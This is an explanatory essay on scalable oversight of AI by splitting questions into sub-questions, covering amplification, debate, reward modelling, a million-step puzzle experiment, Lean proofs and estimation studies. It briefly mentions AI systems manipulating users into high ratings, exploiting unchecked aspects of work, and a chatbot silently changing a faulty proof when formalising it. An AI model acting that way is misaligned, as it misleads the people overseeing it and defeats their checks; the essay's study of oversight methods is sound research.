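# Which questions can be judged through their sub-questions, and which cannot

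## What the assumption says and what it needs

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that asks how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Developers train such systems partly by having people mark their output as good or bad, and training pushes the system towards whatever earns good marks. This works as long as people can tell good from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", among them setting economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. A single person can neither do these tasks nor take in enough of the situation to judge how well someone else does them. Developers could wait several years to see how the economy fared, but a system learns very little from feedback that slow. They could also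 train on a convenient stand-in such as users' reported satisfaction, but the paper warns that the system may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

A more everyday case of this difficulty is the autonomous agent, an AI system that carries out long jobs on its own. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), even an expert would find such an agent's full output very hard to judge directly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the same problem mathematically. People want a function f: X → Y that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. Given a situation x, the AI can return f(x) or something that merely resembles it, and the supervisor cannot directly tell which.

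One remedy is to judge the work through its parts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes this approach for an AI system that condenses a thousand people's opinions into a single group statement. The supervisor keeps dividing the task into smaller ones until a person can reliably oversee each of them. This approach assumes that correct verdicts on the parts add up to a correct verdict on the whole.

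### A question that splits, and one that may not

Suppose a company has a rule, rule X, that no clause in its contracts may expose it to unlimited liability. A supplier sends a contract of 40 clauses, and the company wants to know whether any of them breaks rule X. This is the *root question*. It splits into 40 smaller questions of the form "does clause 17 break rule X?", and together they form a *decomposition tree* with the root at the top. A lawyer can answer each smaller question directly by reading one clause, so these are *leaf questions*, which are not split further. The lawyer is the *judge*, the person (in other settings, the trusted model) who decides the leaves. The *recombination rule* g turns a question's sub-answers a₁, …, aₙ into its answer, A = g(a₁, …, aₙ). For this contract, g is the logical "or", so the root answer is yes if at least one leaf answer is yes. Larger trees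 have several levels, with a recombination rule at every fork.

Whether the contract with the same 40 clauses is good for the company is a question that does not obviously split. Some sub-questions are easy to think of, such as whether the price is fair, whether the supplier will deliver, how easily the company can get out, and what else it could do with the money. But the list has no natural end, and the lawyer has not been given a g to combine the answers. The weight of one answer also depends on another, since a difficult exit matters little if the supplier is dependable and a great deal if it is not. Somebody who knows the business well may still be able to split the question.

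### Three methods built on splitting

In iterated amplification, the method that Christiano and colleagues proposed, a human expert H answers a question Q with help from several copies of a model X that is still in training. H asks the copies useful sub-questions, one after another, and after a fixed number of rounds uses their answers to write an answer to Q. Christiano and colleagues call this combination of H and the copies Amplifyᴴ(X). X then learns to produce the combination's answer in a single step. At the start X answers at random, so H has to work without its help. X soon learns the simple questions that H can answer alone. H can then rely on X for those while attempting slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn, and the process repeats. Because human time is scarce, a further model learns to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines the answers. The finished X answers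 directly, because the sub-questions are needed only to produce training data. Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting up questions need not be efficient, since X still has something to learn from if ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy alone.

Pushed to its limit, amplification approximates an endless hierarchy of people. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine, so every helper has helpers. Nobody can build HCH, but we can use it to ask what amplification could achieve if the learning were perfect. The question is then what unlimited copies of one person could work out if each had only a little time.

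*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) instead proposes a zero-sum debate between two AI systems. Both see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. The debate follows a single path through it, and the judge rules on the point at the end. One path can stand for the tree because each debater has an incentive to attack the other's weakest point, so if the best attack on Bali fails, the weaker ones would have failed too.

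A counting problem shows how the recombination rule works in a debate. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many of them lie in the lower and upper halves of that range. The judge checks that the two half-counts add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 halvings, the two disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has then done about 30 additions and one primality test, whereas a direct count would have needed a billion tests. Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. They show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge whose working time grows only polynomially with the length of the question can settle every problem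 in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer the result as an analogy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* puts less weight on the result, arguing that even a superhuman computer is unlikely to solve the worst cases of such problems, so a theory of oversight should start from what systems can learn.

Recursive reward modelling begins with an ordinary reward model, which learns from a user's feedback to score behaviour. Its scores are then used to train an agent. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed that an agent trained this way, Aₖ₋₁, should help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent, Aₖ. For example, to give feedback unaided to an agent that writes fantasy novels, the user would have to read and assess a whole book. An assistant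 could instead summarise the plot, check the spelling, and assess the character development and prose, and the user would judge the novel from these reports. Each of these tasks is narrower than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistant by the same method. Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which every manager evaluates only the people who report to them. They class it as an instance of amplification that uses reward modelling where Christiano and colleagues used supervised learning.

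### The factored cognition hypothesis

The three methods share an assumption about thinking in general. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit research organisation Ought, introduces it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. You probably couldn't answer one from a field of physics you have never heard of. Now you can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who each have 15 minutes too but work so fast that they reply at once. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the second tier holds 10,000 workers, and a fifth tier would hold ten billion. Ought left open which tasks would still be out of reach, and used "factored cognition" for any mechanism that breaks sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. The factored cognition hypothesis is the optimistic view that any answer worth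 having can be reached through a tree of small tasks, each doable by a person with little time and little context.

Rafael Harth's essay sequence, also called *Factored Cognition*, defines the term more simply, as recursively decomposing difficult problems into simpler ones. To make the hypothesis precise, Harth defines an explanation of a statement s as a set of statements s₁, …, sₙ together with one more statement, "s₁ and … and sₙ imply s". The extra statement is the recombination rule written out, so an opponent can attack it like any other. For an idealised debate, the hypothesis is that every question has a tree for the correct answer in which the judge can verify every leaf. For amplification, the hypothesis is that HCH answers every question correctly. This version has to be stronger because a good tree doesn't help if the people in HCH do not find it. Harth was moderately optimistic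 about debate and leaned against HCH.

### Doing a task and judging an answer

Splitting a task in order to do it differs from splitting a question in order to judge an answer. Twenty authors could write a novel by taking a chapter each, but a critic judging the novel would consider its plot, character and prose, which all run across the chapters. A division that works well for writing the novel may therefore be useless for judging it. In Ought's experiments at the end of 2018, people broke tasks down in order to carry them out. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) records a move to breaking down evaluation.

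Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, since the evaluator already has an answer to examine. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take an enormous amount of computation, but anyone can check a proposed trip by tracing it on the map. They grant that the assumption fails for questions with very few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions, because the answer alone gives the evaluator nothing to inspect. It holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

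Amplification uses decomposition both to answer a question and to judge answers to it. H splits Q with a tree designed for answering it, and the resulting answer becomes the standard that X has to match.

### Five conditions

Verdicts on the parts give a sound verdict on the whole only if five conditions hold. The papers that propose the methods state some of these conditions and leave others implicit.

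1. Someone can find the split.
2. Each part is easier to judge than the whole.
3. A judge can decide each part without seeing the rest.
4. Someone knows the recombination rule, and the rule is correct.
5. Errors in the parts either do no harm to the whole or are errors that someone can find.

The 40 clauses are already numbered, so nobody has to work out how to split the question. Most questions have no ready-made split. Amplification depends most on being able to find one, because a person, or a model imitating one, has to think up the sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues name as their key assumption that a human can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Harth doubts HCH on this point because good sub-questions tend to come late, after one has answered several worse ones. If every answered sub-question adds a fraction c to one's present understanding, then understanding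 after t of them is proportional to (1 + c)ᵗ, so it depends almost entirely on how many rounds of asking and answering a single mind gets. Someone who thinks about a problem for years gets a great many, whereas a member of HCH gets a handful. Nor can that member easily delegate the search for the next sub-question, since the helpers do not share the understanding that would suggest it. Scale may partly compensate. A tree that forks in two at each of 99 levels contains about 10³⁰ people, which might be enough for a crude search through possible splits to work. Debate requires less of people here, as Irving and colleagues note, because the debaters supply the lines of attack and can do so even where no human could.

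The sub-questions must also cover the whole question. In recursive reward modelling, if the evaluation leaves out an aspect of the work, the new agent may handle that aspect in any way. If nobody checks the fantasy novel for plagiarism, the agent isn't penalised for plagiarism. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent propose the split and another look for what it omits. This helps only if the second agent can recognise the omission.

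It is easy to split a question into sub-questions that are as hard as the whole. "Is this contract good for us?" might split into "are the terms fair?" and "is the supplier sound?", but the first of these mostly restates the original question. Recursive reward modelling needs the task of agent Aₖ₋₁ to be simpler and narrower than the task of agent Aₖ at every level. If that holds, and mistakes stay bounded, Leike and colleagues think one could argue by induction that the whole hierarchy is sound, as in a proof about the natural numbers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting into easier parts among the candidate remedies for tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, though some parts may remain matters of judgement however finely one divides them.

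If a judge can decide each part without seeing the rest, a tree of sub-questions can cover more than one person could read. A judge who has to study everything before deciding anything gains nothing from the split. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) therefore describes small, mostly context-free pieces, which people can supervise without knowing the big picture. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. H looks only at small portions of the document, and H's questions shrink until each depends on an isolated fact. Even the contract can fail this condition. Clause 17 may limit the company's liability for "Losses", a term that clause 1 defines, and a judge who sees only clause 17 can misread it. Sending the definition along with the clause fixes this, provided that each clause depends on only a few others. Irving and colleagues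 raise a similar worry about a debate 100 statements long, of which the judge can hold only three in mind at a time. In theory three are enough, just as an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score, but they suspect that real people would judge less well that way.

Correct answers to the leaf questions can still produce a wrong overall answer if they are combined by the wrong rule. Suppose rule X had capped the company's *total* liability under the contract at one million. Clause 8 exposes it to 600,000 and clause 31 to another 600,000. Each clause passes when the lawyer reads it alone, but together they exceed the cap. The tree would now need to ask how much liability each clause creates and add the answers, instead of combining them with "or". In a debate about many considerations, one debater can summarise the evidence and the other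 can challenge any aspect of the summary. Irving and colleagues consider this procedure perfect when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they are unsure about more complex cases.

Christiano and colleagues compare two designs for a city's public transport, a much more complex case than addition. Their tree runs from usefulness, cost and risk down to waiting times, bottlenecks, maintenance and the interest on the city's debt. Most of what is near the bottom could be looked up or estimated. At the top, someone has to make value judgements about how to weigh different benefits against each other and which risks are acceptable. The hope is that X will learn these judgements from H along with everything else, but no outside standard exists that would expose a bad weighting. Christiano and colleagues note that where there is no ground truth, one can use the decomposition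 to define the task. A mistake in the definition then looks like a correct answer.

Judges also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. How such errors affect the root answer depends on g. Suppose all 40 clauses comply with the original rule X, and the lawyer wrongly flags a compliant clause one time in a hundred, independently of the others. The chance that at least one false flag turns the root answer into a yes is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If instead exactly one clause breaks the rule and the lawyer misses it, the root answer is wrongly no, even if the other 39 answers are correct. If the question were whether *most* clauses favour the supplier, a single mistake would rarely change the answer. A *stable decomposition* is one in which small errors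 in the sub-answers leave the answer above them unchanged.

A company can use a fragile rule if it can find the errors. It can remove most false alarms by rereading every clause that the lawyer flagged, but it has no reason to reread a clause that the lawyer wrongly passed. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes grow into larger mistakes in the next, and suggest limiting them with ensembles of agents or agents trained to find mistakes. Debate depends on finding errors more than on any other condition. Its central claim, according to Irving and colleagues, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", meaning that a capable opponent can find the false part and show it to the judge. However, both debaters may fail to find the flaw in a false argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points to a 2025 protocol that avoids this problem when the decomposition is sufficiently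 stable, so debate also needs individual errors to do little harm.

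## A puzzle of a million moves, and formal proofs

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle suits decomposition very well, except that one wrong move ruins the solution. The solution is already divided into separate moves, and anyone who can see where the disks are can judge the next move without knowing how they got there. The puzzle is therefore a good test of the fifth condition, which concerns what happens to errors.

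The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading language models of the time usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues then had a small, cheap model solve the twenty-disk puzzle without a wrong move.

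### One move per call

They did this by making a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the position of every disk, the previous move and a two-line strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, and that position goes into the prompt for the next call. Each prompt contains only what the next move requires, so the model avoids the growing record of earlier moves that makes its output less reliable when it writes out the whole solution in one go.

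The split also creates more than a million chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps fail independently, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. At 99% accuracy, it has about the same chance of completing 100 steps. To have a 95% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, it would need an error rate of about one in 20 million.

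The formula also assumes that p stays the same as the task grows, which is not always true. In an early experiment, the research group EleutherAI had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, work out nested arithmetic expressions one operation at a time. It got 66% of the shallowest expressions right, 39% of those one level deeper, and 17% of those two levels deeper. Splitting still helped a great deal, since the model got only 15%, 4% and 2% right when it had to answer at once. But individual steps went wrong more often in the deeper expressions, and EleutherAI suggested that each step had become too complex for the model. In the disk puzzle, by contrast, Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks.

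### Voting on every move

No model they tested was accurate enough to make a million moves unaided, so they chose each move by voting. They sampled answers from the model until one answer had k more votes than any other, then used it as the move. The effect of this rule is easiest to work out in the worst case, where all the wrong answers are the same.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and each sample is independent of the others. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now swap every vote in the sequence, right for wrong. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is more likely than the second by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. This factor does not depend on w, so it is the same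 for every such pair. The odds of the right answer winning are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, which gives

error per move = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

If a model is right 99% of the time, p/(1 − p) is 99, so each vote added to the required lead multiplies the odds of a correct result by 99.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong move | Average votes per move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
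|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.04 | practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.06 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 99% |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 votes to 4 takes a third more calls and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. A puzzle 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger for the same chance of success, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

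Voting costs this little only if each call covers few moves. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves in a row, a model with 99% accuracy per move would get the whole batch right about once in 23,000 tries, so a vote could go on for a very long time before the right batch appeared. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. On this account, splitting a task finely helps mainly because errors can then be corrected at low cost.

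### The run

To choose a model, they estimated each candidate's error rate per move and projected the cost of a full run with a 95% chance of success. Among the commercial models, o3-mini made the fewest errors, but OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which does no extended reasoning before it answers, was much cheaper overall. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have cost even less, but its hosting service was less dependable. They chose gpt-4.1-mini with a required lead of three, which meant over three million calls. They estimated that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models.

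Before counting votes, the researchers also discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) or broke the required format. Short answers were wrong about once in a thousand, and answers longer than about 700 tokens about once in ten. In one long answer, the model made an early mistake about which disks it could move, found three legal moves where the strategy promised one, and kept trying to resolve the contradiction until it ran out of space. Discarding such answers barely changed the average error rate because they were so rare, but it did more to prevent several samples from failing on the same move. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves in the whole run. When the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong on many more moves than that. Discarding these answers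 removed some of those shared errors.

The run finished without an error. Three votes settled the great majority of moves, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but the model read the third peg's list backwards in the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for this move. It took disk 14 for the top disk when the top disk was number 2, so it moved disk 13 onto that peg. One of these answers then wrote disk 13 at the beginning of the peg's list and another wrote it at the end. Because the count required exact matches, the same misreading split the wrong votes between two answers. The right answer won, but the vote would have been closer if the model had made its mistake more consistently.

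### When the samples share an error

Voting removes errors that vary from sample to sample, but it makes the result worse when the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose the model is right only 40% of the time on one move and its wrong answers agree. A single sample is then wrong 60% of the time, a vote with a required lead of three is wrong 77% of the time, and a vote with a required lead of ten is wrong 98% of the time. One such move among the million would probably ruin the run, whatever the average accuracy.

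*Correlated errors*, which tend to occur together because they share a cause, therefore limit what voting can achieve. If something misleads every sample on one move in a million, the chance of completing the twenty-disk puzzle cannot rise above about 35%, however many votes one collects. A whole body of evidence about an AI system can have the same weakness. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples or using a mix of models. These changes would help if the cause lies in one wording or one model, but not much if the question misleads every model.

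Christiano had seen in 2016 that his proposal for amplification needed something like this vote. If a person combines the work of ten copies of a model, and each copy has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the combination has nearly a 10% chance of containing a bad contribution. Repeated rounds of amplification would push that chance towards certainty. He therefore wanted to alternate amplification with *reliability amplification*, which makes a system that usually works fail less often, though it also makes the system somewhat less capable. In his simplest version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. All three then vote on which proposals they approve of, and the procedure picks at random among the most approved. If copies fail independently 1% of the time, two or more of the three fail together only about 0.03% of the time. When just one fails, the procedure still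 depends on the other two recognising a good proposal.

The puzzle makes that last part trivial, because each move has one right answer and correct samples match exactly. Many other questions have many good answers. Christiano imagines a system that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers cannot recognise each other's as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. On long projects, each copy may also have its own plan, and adopting one copy's first step makes the group dependent on that copy for the rest, unless the copies can agree on a plan that any of them could continue. The puzzle avoids this problem because the next call needs only the position of the disks and the previous move. Christiano also assumes that a failure affects one copy and not the others. He treats inputs on which the system reliably fails as a separate problem,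 which he calls security amplification.

### What people supplied

Meyerson and colleagues defined what counted as a step and put the strategy into every prompt. Models most often suggest this strategy when nobody gives them one, but the experiment did not depend on their finding it. The researchers say they tested execution, not insight. They also acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle, so the experiment is interesting only because it shows how long a chain of unreliable steps can become. It gives strong evidence that errors in a very long chain are manageable once someone has a good way to split the problem into steps, but almost no evidence about finding one.

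Meyerson and colleagues made a small attempt at the harder problem, using multiplication. Some model calls proposed ways to split a product into two simpler tasks, with a rule for combining the results. Other calls voted on the proposals, solved the pieces and voted on the solutions. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit product in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is an advance on the puzzle because the system had to find each split itself, but good ways of splitting a multiplication are common knowledge. The researchers leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can break into such small steps, or for which finding the steps would take too much computation.

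### Proofs that a computer checks

A vote only compares a model's answers with each other. For this puzzle, a short program could do better by checking a finished solution against the rules. If every move is legal and the last one completes the stack on the third peg, the solution is right, however unreliable the model that produced it. Mathematicians can get the same assurance by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step.

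A formal proof is a decomposition tree with the theorem at the root. The theorem follows from intermediate statements, each of which follows from others, down to definitions, axioms and results already proved. Each leaf question is whether one line follows from certain other lines by a permitted rule. The recombination rule is "and", so a single false step invalidates the proof. Lean also checks each inference from the parts to the whole. Harth adds this inference to an explanation as an extra statement so that opponents can attack it. If the author skips a step, Lean requires the keyword "sorry" in its place, which makes gaps easy to count. When OpenAI released proofs of ten longstanding problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry".

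A much larger release that autumn was only partly protected in this way. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 families of problems. It withdrew three a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had spread through several manuscripts. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he argues that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

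By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but he worried that possibly serious errors might remain in the majority that had not been formally checked. Human experts have to read those proofs to check them, which can be difficult. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague had been unable to understand the manuscript on a favourite problem.

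### What the checker cannot confirm

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement at its root, but not that the statement means what people intended. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". The statement is then easy to prove, since any even number n is 1 + (n − 1), and Lean will accept the proof. Checking the leaves and recombinations won't reveal the mistake, because they are all correct and the mistake is in the wording of the root question.

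A person has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, which is a large part of formal proof's value to a supervisor. But it still takes human judgement, and outsiders have reason to do it themselves. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how OpenAI, which supplied the August proofs, also helped to formalise them.

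A related problem is that the formal proof may not match the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the successful check as confirmation of the written argument would have accepted a false one.

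They found similar mismatches in the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it a weaker result. Elsewhere, both a bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Hansen considers the problem unlikely to be fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is then secure, but it rests on different steps from those in the paper. A mathematician who wants to reuse the written lemma still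 has to check it by hand.

There may be no general method for checking that a translation is faithful. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is, in the general case, harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that for every program. This worst-case result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but experts can still settle the meaning of a particular theorem, as they routinely do.

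A valid proof also doesn't show that a result is new or worth having, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one of the thirty had been formally verified. Lean could in principle check the other twenty-nine, but an expert like Buzzard would still have to judge which results are relevant.

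## Estimating an unknown number

An estimate can be close even when every part of it is wrong, because a part that is too high can offset one that is too low. In a formal proof or a solution to the disk puzzle, a single wrong step ruins the whole. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested splitting questions into parts to estimate quantities whose true values they could look up, so there is good evidence on when splitting helps and when it does harm.

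People often call these questions Fermi problems, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who could make good estimates from very little data. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) gives the example of how much the oceans would rise if the ice caps melted. Nobody expects an exact answer, and in Science Olympiad contests any estimate of the right order of magnitude earns full marks.

Few people have any idea how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, but most can guess at the quantities that determine the number. Someone who estimates 205 million people, 3.6 people per family, cameras in 70% of families, Polaroids as 30% of those cameras, five packs per owner and 85% of the film in colour gets about 51 million packs, which is the true figure. Someone who doubles the share of Polaroids and halves the number of packs per owner gets the same total with two of the estimates wrong.

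### How errors combine in a product

When an estimate is a product of several parts, its error depends on the factor by which each part is off. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the logarithmic error of the answer is the sum of the logarithmic errors of the parts. If those errors are independent and not biased in one direction, their variances add, so n parts that each have a typical logarithmic error of σ give an answer with a typical logarithmic error of σ√n.

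Suppose an estimate is the product of four factors, each typically off by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by √4 = 2 doublings, or a factor of 4. If all four errors are in the same direction, it is off by four doublings, or a factor of 16. With independent errors, splitting the estimate is therefore more accurate than a direct guess that is off by a factor of 10, but less accurate than one that is off by a factor of 1.5. To match the better guess, each of the four factors would have to be typically off by only about 22%.

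Real errors usually fall between these two cases. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical error is σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). A correlation of one third raises the factor of 4 to about 7, and if the correlation is above roughly 0.6, the direct guess that is off by a factor of 10 is more accurate.

### Experiments on people

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania up to five questions each. Half the students answered each question directly, and half answered a list of sub-questions, which two of the researchers and another professor had written before any of them knew the answers. The score was the estimate divided by the true value, or the true value divided by the estimate, whichever was larger. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 5 means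 the estimate was five times too high or too low.

Splitting a question into sub-questions gave significantly better estimates in nine of 13 comparisons and worse ones in only one, where the error was 6.0 instead of 5.9. It made little difference to estimates of the number of American families, which students could already guess to within a factor of 1.4. For the weight of tobacco produced in the United States, it cut the median error from 103 to 2.1 in one group, from 18 to 7.4 in another and from 9.0 to 5.7 in a third. Of all the direct answers about tobacco, 64% were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers that used sub-questions.

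The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia's high schools had sent in to win a rock concert. Splitting the question reduced the median error from 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in the other. These were the largest gains in the experiment, but the answers were still useless. The students had to estimate the city's population, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those pupils who took part, and the number of cards each participant sent. Almost all of the difficulty is in the last two estimates, and someone who cannot guess the total has little basis for estimating them either.

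Armstrong and colleagues concluded that splitting helps in most situations. MacGregor and Armstrong narrowed that conclusion in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), after reanalysing this study and a 1988 study by MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. In six of the 1988 problems, the true number had more than seven digits and people's direct guesses varied widely. Splitting cut the typical error on those six from 99 to 3. In five others, the numbers were smaller and people largely agreed, and splitting raised the error from 1.8 to 2.3.

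They then ran their own experiment with 280 people and ten quantities, all but one about the United States. The table gives the average error ratios.

| Quantity | True value | Direct guess | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
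| Area (square miles) | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the question helped with five of the six large quantities and hurt with three of the four small ones. Half of the ten differences could be due to chance, but the gains on area, accidents and wheat and the loss on immigrants are very unlikely to be.

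Independent errors that cancel do not fully explain the gain on car accidents. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, and even the highest of these were far too low. The middle half of the split estimates covered a wider range, from 1.2 million to 63 million, but it contained the true number. MacGregor and Armstrong had expected direct guesses to be too low, because people with no feeling for very large numbers tend to pick a more reasonable-looking one. They admit that the 1975 paper originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and that later papers repeated the figure without questioning it.

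Splitting the question made the estimates of Argentine immigrants worse. The direct guesses mostly lay between 2,000 and 20,000, and the split ones between 4,000 and 550,000. One sub-question asked for the population of the United States, about 250 million, so the other factors had to multiply to about one in 90,000 to reach 2,800 immigrants. Very small fractions are probably as hard to judge as very large numbers. People's answers to the parts also varied as much as their answers to the whole, so this split did not meet the second condition, that each part be easier than the whole.

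Splitting helped mostly by preventing very large errors. It did not produce more nearly correct answers, since 9.0% of the split estimates came within 10% of the truth, compared with 10.9% of the direct guesses. Both groups were far too confident, expecting about a third or more of their answers to be that close.

MacGregor and Armstrong advise splitting a quantity into parts only if people are unsure of it, it probably has seven or more digits, and their estimates of the parts vary less than their estimates of the whole. The number of digits is a rough guide at best, since the same distance has more digits in inches than in miles. MacGregor's later chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), keeps most of this advice and warns that products are especially sensitive to correlated errors. It also suggests splitting the same quantity in several ways and combining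 the results, which should help most when the splits have few parts in common.

### Where a direct guess did as well

*Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016) reports that decomposition reduced error by 35% on average. That average is a poor guide to any one question, because in a single experiment decomposition made one estimate fifty times better and another nearly ten times worse. Some experiments found no benefit.

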